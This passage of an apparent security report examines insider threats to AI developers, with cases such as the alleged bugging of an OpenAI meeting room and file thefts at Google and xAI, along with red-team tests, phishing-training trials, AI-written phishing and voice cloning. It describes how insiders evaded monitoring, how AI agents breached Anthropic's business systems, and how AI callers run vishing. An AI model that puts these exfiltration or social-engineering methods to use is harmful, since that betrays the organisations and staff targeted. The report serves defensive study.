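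In December 2023, about 19 months after the engineer's first upload, Google's monitoring detected him transferring more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google seems to have accepted this at the time. Three weeks later, it learned from an outside source that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new company. Google locked his laptop and searched his past activity only after learning this, and the search revealed the earlier uploads.

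xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses a former engineer of something similar on a shorter timescale. It sued Xuechen Li in August 2025, and what follows is its own account in a civil complaint. Li had helped to develop and train its model Grok. He sold nearly $7 million of company shares, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July, and resigned three days later. xAI found the copying on 11 August when it reviewed the logs of its security software. It says Li admitted at a meeting, and in a handwritten note, that he had taken files and tried to hide the traces. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, an order that preserves the position while a case continues and decides nothing about who is right.

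Ding and Li could both reach the files without anyone's help. Ding's prospective employers had an obvious interest in what he knew, although he began the uploads before the offer arrived. Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked Li for anything. A prospective employer can create an incentive to take files without requesting them, because an engineer who brings useful knowledge expects to do well in the new job.

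### A recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, and have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, and nobody has charged him with espionage, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

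Alfozan had been on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. His software permissions hardly matter to the charge, because the alleged method required only entry to the building. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the Justice Department's announcement, reports that he had no authority to use the meeting room or attend the meetings there.

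OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near it half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him on 5 October as he entered and checked behind the television. The complaint describes this footage as showing him return to the device, though some later reports say it shows him planting it. Prosecutors say that on the same day he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder in another room.

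Prosecutors have since described a much longer operation. They say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many of which may touch on trade secrets (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes the filing). According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors also found AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. If these claims are right, the recording began nearly a month before the device was discovered, although OpenAI thinks somebody installed it only two days before the discovery.

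The alleged motive is the most disputed part. Prosecutors say that during 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" the royal allegedly wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)). He also allegedly wrote that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that prosecutors have not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

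No published evidence shows that the royal asked for secrets, and the job offer alone does not establish it. The closest evidence is in a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He may have been collecting information for a government, or he may have been thinking about a job in Saudi Arabia and wanted to know what his employer was planning.

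His lawyers argue that he is settled in the United States, where he has lived for 15 years and was about to have his citizenship interview. He had bought the family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, for a two-month paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation. In November his lawyers wrote that the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was continuing. Alex Tse, the magistrate judge who first detained him and then allowed his release on a $1 million bond, said at the second hearing that "there is no spy story" before the court at present, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the government asked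 another judge to reverse the release and that the hearing was set for 3 December.

Officials have gone further in public than in court. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, calling the case an alleged attempt to steal communications about "cutting-edge super intelligence technology". OpenAI was more limited in its statement, saying it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company has good reason to reassure people, and what it can detect depends on what it logs. Still, its statement is consistent with the charge, which concerns a microphone.

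A recording of a meeting can help someone who later tries to get the weights. Executives discuss which project matters most, who runs it, when a model will be ready and which security problems remain open. If a developer controls every read of its weights but doesn't check its conference rooms for recording devices, an insider can use those recordings to prepare with less chance of being noticed.

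### The earlier Saudi case at Twitter

An older case, comparable to the allegations against Alfozan, has gone much further in court. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a Saudi go-between with passing users' private information to Saudi officials, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. The users included critics of the Saudi government.

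Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, so his job included dealing with prominent Saudis. An official close to the crown prince gave him a luxury watch in late 2014 and later sent $200,000 to a bank account in Lebanon. Abouammo gave the FBI false documents about the payments. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other offences, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months. An appeals court upheld the conviction but set aside the sentence, and the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a resentencing in June 2025.

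Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who kept Twitter's site running, had access to user data through his work but no reason to look up individuals. According to the charges, he met the same official in Washington in May 2015 and began looking up users within a week of his return, more than 6,000 of them in about six months. In private notes, he wrote down what he hoped to get in return, including a secure post. When Twitter confronted him in December 2015, he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, and he later worked for a foundation connected with the crown prince. He has never stood trial, so the charges remain unproven.

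Both cases involve a well-connected Saudi and the prospect of a position at home. In Abouammo's case, investigators had evidence of gifts, bank transfers and account lookups that followed the contacts, so a jury could connect the reward with the act. In Alfozan's, they have so far described contact, an offer and recordings, but no public evidence connects the three. The Twitter case shows that Saudi officials have recruited technology workers in this way, but not that they did so again with Alfozan.

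Alzabarah's flight is also relevant to how an employer responds in the first hours after a discovery. Twitter told him it knew and sent him home, which gave him a night to leave. OpenAI did not alert the device's owner, added a camera and called the FBI. Alfozan was still in the country nine days after the discovery.

### Money, jobs, loyalty and grievance

Set side by side, the cases differ most in the reward and in who made the first move.

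| Case | First move | Reward | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase agents | Criminals | Bribes, allegedly $200 a picture | Weeks to months | Monitoring; a phone seen at a desk |
| CrowdStrike employee | Not public | $25,000, by the criminals' account | Not public | Internal investigation |
| Williams (guilty plea) | Apparently his own | About $1.3 million | Over two years | Stolen code turned up at a broker |
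| Abouammo (convicted) and Alzabarah (charged) | Saudi official | Watch and $200,000; hope of a post | About a year | Warning from outside |
| KnowBe4's new hire | The applicant | A salary | Minutes after the first malicious act | Security software |
| Ding (convicted) | His own; job offer soon after | A senior post, then his own company | About 19 months | Upload alert, then news from Beijing |
| Li (civil allegation) | Not public | A job at a competitor | 17 days | Review of logs |
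| Alfozan (charged, denies it) | Job offer from a Saudi royal; no known request | None shown | Two days to about a month | Staff found the device |

Most people who sold access or data did so for money, and the amounts varied enormously. An offer of $200 a picture might tempt a support agent in India, but it would not interest an engineer who can sell $7 million of shares. An attacker with a limited budget will therefore look for the cheapest person with good enough access, and the Clorox complaint suggests that this may be somebody at a contractor who resets passwords. However, the Williams case shows that high pay protects less than this reasoning implies.

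In all three cases involving engineers at AI developers, the inducement was a career opportunity. This is difficult for employers because talking to competitors and founding a company are normal in the industry and mostly lawful. Ding would have been hard to distinguish from dozens of colleagues who were also getting job offers, except that he had an undisclosed second job, which companies can require staff to declare. Alfozan also had an outside role, as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, according to CNBC. No public document shows whether OpenAI knew about it.

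Loyalty to a country is harder to isolate as a motive. The jury in Ding's case found that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, and prosecutors showed that he had applied to a state-sponsored talent programme with a promise to help China's computing infrastructure catch up. But he also stood to become rich, and people applying for state funding profess patriotism whether or not they feel it. Screening by nationality would have missed both Abouammo, an American citizen, and Williams, who betrayed an ally of his own country for money.

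A grievance was not clearly the motive in any of these cases, although security advice often warns about disgruntled employees. This could reflect how the cases were selected, since theft for sale leads to prosecutions and resentment more often leads to damage. In 2024, for instance, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model, reportedly after a dispute over computing resources. So few cases support only the conclusion that being contented and successful does not make an employee safe.

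None of these cases involves a proven threat against an employee either. RAND's experts take coercion seriously. A person who acted under threat has strong reasons to keep quiet about it, even in court, so the public record neither supports nor undermines the experts' concern.

### How the insiders were found

Employers' internal controls detected the KnowBe4 impostor, the copying that xAI alleges and some of the Coinbase agents. CrowdStrike credits an internal investigation but does not say what prompted it. Outside information exposed the longer-running cases. Stolen code turned up with a broker, a conference in Beijing listed an unexpected speaker, and, according to a 2018 *New York Times* report, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah.

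Controls caught insiders within days and tips caught them after years, but this pattern partly reflects how the cases arise. An insider whom the controls catch early has a short career, so tips can expose only those the controls missed. The people who lasted longest also had the most access and knew best how their employers watched them. Ding chose a format that the transfer alarm handled badly, and Williams ran the inquiry. Controls that catch a newly hired impostor in 25 minutes may do little against a senior engineer, who is the more important case for weights and oversight controls.

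Luck seems to have played a part in finding the recorder at OpenAI, though the company hasn't explained why anyone looked behind the television. If it was a routine sweep for microphones, then a control worked, but a technician fixing the screen would have found it by chance. OpenAI said that it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. Investigators also had door cameras and a record of Alfozan's queries to an internal tool. Those queries, about room capacities and executives' calendars, were logged before anyone found the recorder. Either nobody had thought to watch for them, or they looked too ordinary to question.

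Almost every case has an earlier moment like this. Google had an explanation it could have checked. Trenchant knew by October 2024 that code was leaking, nearly a year before the arrest. The information existed, but nobody had the time, the authority and enough distance from the suspect to follow it up.

### Cases that never become public

Coinbase dismissed agents months before it told the public, which it did only after a ransom demand. CrowdStrike dismissed its employee a month before the criminals posted his pictures, and made its statement only after the post. The public learned of both cases because the buyers wanted attention. It is reasonable to assume that other employers, in cases where the buyers kept quiet, have dismissed an insider, secured a promise to delete the files and not disclosed the incident.

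They have understandable reasons. A prosecution takes years and can force the company to describe its secrets in court. The evidence may justify a dismissal but be too weak for a criminal charge. Publicity alarms customers and investors, and settlements usually require the former employee's silence. Other developers then learn nothing from the case and may hire the person. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of incidents among AI companies and governments as the second most important measure they considered, after a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by states.

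Undetected insiders are a larger unknown. To use invented numbers, suppose that ten insiders start work in an industry each year and each is discovered after three years. Ten cases would come to light each year, and about 30 insiders would be active at any time. If another ten started each year and were never discovered, the published cases would be the same. A short list of prosecutions therefore doesn't show that betrayal is rare, and the average duration in the table is probably too short because it includes only insiders who were caught.

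The list is skewed in other ways. American courts publish complaints and indictments that many other countries would keep closed, so American victims are overrepresented. Prosecutors also have more reason to pursue cases with a suspected link to China, Russia or Saudi Arabia than cases where an engineer takes files to a domestic competitor, which often lead to a private lawsuit or no legal action at all. The table is therefore a poor profile of the likely insider, because it mainly reflects which cases American prosecutors consider worth a trial.

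## What penetration tests of staff show and what they leave out

Court cases and breach reports mostly describe successful attacks, long after they happen. An organisation can learn sooner by hiring someone to attack it. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break in and then explain how they did it. A red-team assessment usually takes longer. Its testers imitate a particular kind of attacker and measure how the defenders respond. Testers also record failed attempts, which breach counts leave out. Almost all of this evidence concerns deception rather than bribery or threats.

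### How an authorised test works

The organisation and the testers first agree which systems, buildings and groups of staff the testers may target, and for how long. Whoever grants permission must have the authority to do so. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses, and sheriff's deputies arrested two of its testers inside one that belonged to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. An AI developer likewise can't authorise testers to deceive a supplier's help desk or a cloud provider's technicians unless that company agrees, so it needs to get permission in the contract.

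Rules of engagement limit what testers may do within the scope. They usually forbid testers to damage live systems, approach employees' relatives or use employees' private accounts, and they name someone who can stop the test at any hour. They should also require testers to remove whatever they install.

Only a few people know that a test is under way. Even the security analysts aren't told, because defenders behave differently when they expect an attack. Choosing whom to tell is harder when the test concerns privileged staff. The head of security is the obvious person to tell, but the test then can't show how they would have reacted.

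The simplest way to score a test is to count the people who click a link or give something away, but that count shows little about the harm a real attack would cause. A developer could instead ask the testers to retrieve a harmless marker file stored beside the weights, or to get a new login key enrolled on an administrator's account. It would then measure how long the defenders took to notice and cut off access.

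The people tested have not volunteered, and a careless test can hurt them. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent employees an email promising a Christmas bonus of $650. It was a test, about 500 people failed it, and the company apologised after the story became public. Testers can avoid much of this harm by reporting results by team and procedure, without names, and by explaining the test soon afterwards. The employer should also rule out punishment in advance. Fairness is one reason for these precautions. Another is that an employee who felt humiliated by a test may not report the next suspicious call.

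### What the American government's testers found

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure, occasionally publishes the results of its red-team assessments. In August 2026 it described tests of two unnamed organisations, one in government and one in the water sector (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*).

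At the government organisation, the testers sent phishing emails from an internal address, so advice to distrust outside senders would not have helped. They took over several workstations, gained control of the network's central accounts and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources, and nobody stopped them. The testers could read the security team's email and watched low- and medium-severity alerts about their activity arrive and go unanswered. Thousands of false alarms had hidden the real alerts, and CISA also blamed poor communication between departments.

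At the water organisation, three employees clicked a malicious link, and analysts isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Staff at both organisations fell for an email, so the difference in outcome came from how the defenders responded. Neither organisation had a process for revoking stolen access tokens, which keep a session open without a new login, and both underestimated the risks of their cloud systems.

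An earlier test shows how long an intruder can go unnoticed. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, CISA imitates a state attacker without warning, then works with the defenders to fix what it found. It began one at a federal agency in early 2023. The testers entered one part of the network through an unpatched server and the Windows part through phishing, where they found poorly protected administrator credentials (summary on Publicnow, 2024). ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody noticed for five months. CISA (2024) concluded that the agency had too few controls, handled its logs badly and looked mainly for signs of known attacks. Scattered teams and slow procedures also hindered the defenders. CISA recommended several layers of defence, so that an intruder who gets past one still meets another.

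In a third case, at a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test, the testers failed to get in by deceiving staff. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, they sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee responded and ran two malicious files, but a technical control the testers hadn't known about blocked the files. The testers then got in through a web shell, a program for controlling a server remotely, which WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) traces to a previous security assessment by another firm. From there they reached a domain controller, which manages a network's accounts, and, according to CISA (2024), a control panel for industrial equipment. CISA criticised the organisation for relying too heavily on security software installed on individual machines. It also found that managers had given low priority to a weakness their own security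 team had identified.

These organisations are not AI developers, and the testers mostly approached staff by email, so the results cannot show how a developer's help desk would handle a call. They are better evidence about whether defenders notice an intrusion. In one test, CISA gained lasting access at a large infrastructure organisation whose security it described as mature, and the defenders did not react even when the testers deliberately tried to set off alarms (CISA, 2023). CISA advised establishing what normal network activity looks like, testing regularly and using phishing-resistant authentication wherever possible. However, there are few cases, and CISA chose which ones to publish.

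### Telephone contests and AI callers

Some evidence about phone calls comes from DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas that has hosted vishing (voice phishing) contests, with some gaps, since 2010. In the first contest, participants researched large companies, then phoned their employees in front of an audience. They scored points for obtaining facts such as which web browser the company used. The rules barred them from asking for passwords or financial details. The IDG News Service reported that only five of the 135 employees they reached gave nothing away.

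This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these employees had no strong reason to think the name of a browser was worth protecting. Many were probably used to answering questions from strangers. The contestants were also self-selected and had practised. Their success shows that people will chat to a plausible caller, which helps an attacker gather names and details. It doesn't show that a trained help-desk agent would skip a mandatory call-back and reset an engineer's login. Controlled trials of training are better suited to that question.

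The contests do resemble real attacks in one way, because a caller who meets resistance can hang up and try somebody else. If each help desk agent refuses an impostor 80% of the time, an attacker who reaches five agents, each deciding independently, has a 67% chance of finding one who helps (1 − 0.8^5). Training that raises the refusal rate to 90% still leaves a 41% chance. The desk does much better if the first refusal blocks resets on that account until someone reaches the real employee.

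AI callers make repeated attempts easier, since even a mediocre one could ring every agent on every shift. At DEF CON in 2024, a human team reportedly narrowly beat AI callers run by Lisa Flynn and Perry Carpenter, who works for the training firm KnowBe4. A single exhibition match can't establish whether humans or AI callers are more persuasive, and the result probably understates what AI can do now because the systems have improved greatly since then.

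### Cathedral and Anthropic

The best-known recent test of a leading AI developer mainly tested its suppliers' software. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited weaknesses in third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

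Cathedral claimed in a draft report that the agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours. They reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

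The two companies also disagree about how the test was conducted. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained that Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and said it had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

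Much of what the two companies say is compatible. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to breach its own software, so the 12-hour figure may be accurate but leave out most of the effort. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Its statement doesn't make clear how much went unnoticed or how long the agents had been inside before the first alert. Both companies have interests to protect. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while Anthropic has customers to reassure.

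Neither account mentions anyone being deceived, so the episode does not show how well Anthropic's staff resist an impostor. Such programmes normally forbid outsiders to deceive employees, which is sensible when anyone can take part. OpenAI faced a similar test in September. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that researchers needed less than 72 hours to break into ChatGPT. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they were working within a bug-hunting programme. The flaws they found exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Yildirim.

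The information Cathedral reached would still help someone planning to approach staff, much as a recording of an executives' meeting would. Pay records, for instance, show who might welcome an offer.

### What AI developers say they test

No leading AI developer appears to have published the results of a test in which someone tried to deceive or recruit its current staff. The closest example is in *Hacking Google*, a documentary series Google released in 2022. Members of the company's red team recall a test from about a decade earlier, in which they sent employees gifts that plugged into their computers. The team used the access this gave them to reach confidential plans for a consumer product, the computerised spectacles Google Glass.

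Other developers describe their testing in general terms. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safety commitments, Anthropic said it expected periodic, independent tests by expert red-teamers. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it had engaged the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Neither company said whether the testers would phone the help desk, or published how often the testers succeeded. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report would help attackers. But a developer could safely publish whether it had an outside team test account recovery in the past year, and whether it fixed the problems the team found.

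### Why recruitment goes almost untested

Testers rarely offer real bribes or threaten anyone. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's 2018 framework for testing financial institutions, forbids them to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. This restraint is justified because a fake threat to an employee's child still frightens the employee, and a fake bribe may tempt someone who would never have received a genuine offer. The employer then has to decide what to do about an employee who failed under artificial conditions.

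Time also limits what these tests can show. European rules for testing large financial firms require an active phase of at least 12 weeks, which is long by commercial standards. Williams, the Trenchant manager, took his employer's secrets over about three years. A recruiter can spend months on friendship and small favours before asking for anything, and no employer will or should pay testers to befriend its engineers for that long.

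Some police forces, including New York's, run integrity tests, in which officers meet a staged opportunity to steal or take a bribe. RAND includes occasional tests of this sort among its measures for SL4. Even if a developer accepted the ethical problems, it would learn only a limited amount from such tests. Suppose it made a convincing fake offer to all 50 people who can read its weights, and each had a 2% chance of accepting. By the same arithmetic as in Nevo's example, all 50 would refuse about 36% of the time. Fifty refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the true figure was much lower than 2%. Someone who refuses a clumsy offer this year might also accept a better one after a divorce or a failed promotion.

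### Safer substitutes

A developer can test whether staff would report an attempt to recruit them without testing whether they would accept. Staff agree in advance to such tests in general, and a tester later sends a few of them an unexpected offer of paid consulting. The developer records how many report the offer and how quickly someone responds to the reports, but not who stayed silent. The test shows whether the reporting channel works, which also matters for employees who are being coerced.

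In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do at each stage. It takes a few hours and harms nobody. The organiser might announce that a broker has obtained a piece of secret code, ask who will investigate, and then reveal that the chosen investigator is a suspect. An exercise like this could have exposed the same problem at Trenchant. But participants tend to describe what the policy requires, and they may act differently when the suspect is a friend and a model is due for release.

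The most informative substitute is a simulated insider with real access. Starks describes a similar test at the water organisation. After the analysts had shut the testers out, a few informed staff gave them the access they would have had if nobody had noticed. The testers then reached sensitive systems and cloud resources before defenders caught them again, near the industrial controls. Without this second phase, CISA would have learned only that the initial defences worked.

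A developer could also ask a trusted engineer to play the insider using their normal account. The engineer would try to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights, or to weaken a rule in a test copy of a safety classifier. Written authorisation, a harmless target and an observer who can stop the attempt would keep the risk low. The exercise can show how far a willing insider would get, and whether the access limits, the second approver and the monitoring would stop them, but not how likely betrayal is, because the volunteer has agreed to misbehave and faces no prison sentence. The colleague who approves the volunteer's request has not agreed to be tested, and needs the same protection from blame as an employee who clicks a link in a phishing test.

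## Experiments on deception, training and authentication

A penetration test shows how one organisation coped on one occasion. Finding out whether a defence works requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. Researchers have done this several times for anti-phishing training, because many companies already send staff fake phishing emails and can easily vary what happens after a click. There is much less research on deceptive phone calls, and almost none on how help desks handle account resets.

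### Two large trials of training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, were sent eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a training page, a method called embedded training. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

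On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance because the study included so many people, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook account, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

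The hospital also required all employees to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. This comparison is weaker because there was no untrained group.

An earlier trial found that training did harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) describe a 15-month trial at a large logistics, transport and finance company, in which more than 14,000 employees received eight fake phishing emails each. The researchers counted "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on a false page. Half the employees saw a training page after such a mistake. That half committed 2,730 dangerous actions in total, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

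Reading the page was optional. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe. Some may therefore have concluded that the company was catching the bad emails for them, though Lain and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

In the same trial, a short warning above a suspicious email cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998, and a longer warning did no better. Warning people as they decide apparently works much better than teaching them after a mistake. However, software can show the warning only if it has already flagged the email, and an engineer gets no such warning when someone calls their personal mobile.

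### Why the benefit was small

At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the phishing training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than those who left early. The training may have helped them, or more careful employees may have been more likely to finish it.

Embedded training also misses most staff each time, because only people who click see it. About 10% clicked in a typical round, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

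Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, concluded that such training helps by periodically reminding staff that phishing exists, and that staff rarely read the content. They see phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the employees who fall for it most. If this is right, an engineer who knows the training material well can still click a phishing link when distracted.

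These employees were free to close the page, so compulsory training might work better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested a compulsory course in a trial with 12,511 participants at an American financial technology company. Afterwards, 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked on a fake email. The title overstates the result, because the company let only 462 people go untrained and the margin of error on their click rate is nearly three percentage points either way. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed one as small as the hospital's.

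Some people click on phishing emails far more often than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, the study still found that a click followed by a training page made the next click more likely, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that appealed to emotion, largely removed this effect. The university showed a page to everyone who clicked, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

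### What a click measures

All these trials count clicks, or actions soon after a click, and critics doubt that these counts are a good measure of security. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that click rates give an incomplete picture of how staff behave, and has developed a scale for rating how hard a fake email is to recognise. When Rozema and Davis applied the scale, the click rate rose from 7% on easy emails to 15% on hard ones. A security manager can therefore meet a target for low click rates by sending easier emails.

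A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a breach. In the university data, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered credentials only 3% of the time in the rounds that measured it. Even a stolen password may be useless if the company requires a second proof of identity that the attacker can't copy.

Click rates also don't measure reporting, which may be where staff help most. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 employees got the same phishing email, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes, which would let the security team warn the rest. Training that made people report sooner could therefore be more useful than click rates suggest. Ho and colleagues did not measure this, and Rozema and Davis found no significant effect on how often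 or how quickly people reported.

None of these trials involved a phone call, so they do not test whether a yearly course would help a help desk agent refuse an impostor. They do give reason to doubt that it would.

### Lures written by AI

The largest test of personalised AI-written phishing took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent one fake email to each of 7,741 staff addresses. Some emails were generic, while others drew on public information about the recipient and were written by either an AI system or a researcher.

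| Type of email | Emails delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

The AI emails cost about three cents each. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, whereas most recipients of the generic emails did not. Among staff with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on the generic emails, depending on the group, so personalisation probably came closer to doubling the rate.

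For a small team, the human result is more worrying than the AI's. The researcher, an expert on phishing, spent only seven minutes on each target. With 99 emails delivered, the researcher's true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 33%, but even 16% is well above the AI's rate. The AI's rate is probably out of date. The university had warned staff that a test was coming, and for privacy the research team used models it could run on its own machines, which were weaker than the best commercial models even then.

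*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier and much smaller trial, with results first released in 2024, that found no gap between AI and human experts. The trial divided 101 recruited volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails used for comparison. With about 25 people in each group, the study could not have detected a moderate difference between the experts and the AI. In both trials, cheap automated emails outperformed generic ones. The trials' results differ on whether AI had caught up with a skilled person, and neither trial tested the models available now.

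In the German trial, the staff with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they wrote vaguer emails that used fewer of the personal details. A better model or a person might write more specific emails, so the lower click rate is not much comfort to well-known researchers.

### AI callers

The evidence on automated calls is more limited. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI caller on volunteers and found that it could hold a conversation and obtain sensitive information. Volunteers have less to lose than an employee guarding a real account, and may be more willing to cooperate.

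Asking people how they would respond has the opposite problem. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), participants said they would comply with only 6.6% of deceptive calls, against 48.3% of phishing emails. Distrust was the most common reason they gave for refusing the calls. They may genuinely distrust an imaginary caller, but the employees at Twitter and in the 2026 campaign dealt with a real one who had a plausible reason to ring, and some of them complied.

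### What listeners can tell about a cloned voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners could tell that a voice was artificial and, separately, whether they could tell that it belonged to the wrong person. Listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. When they heard a clone and the real speaker, they judged the two voices to be the same person about 80% of the time.

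In *VIPBench*, Tang (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners who compared recordings of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with a genuine recording of the same speaker, they judged the two to be different people 41% of the time. This clone was less convincing than the one Barrington and colleagues used, although the study is newer. Results can vary greatly with the cloning software, so no single error rate applies to every attack.

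AI voices may be even harder to detect in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips from invented scam calls to 22 people, who correctly identified only 37.5% as human or AI. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The sample is tiny, and only two people recorded the human clips, reading a script with the "ums" written in. The study is therefore weak evidence that people do worse than chance, but it suggests that hesitation and emotion are poor signs of a real person.

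### Whether a familiar voice can still serve as a check

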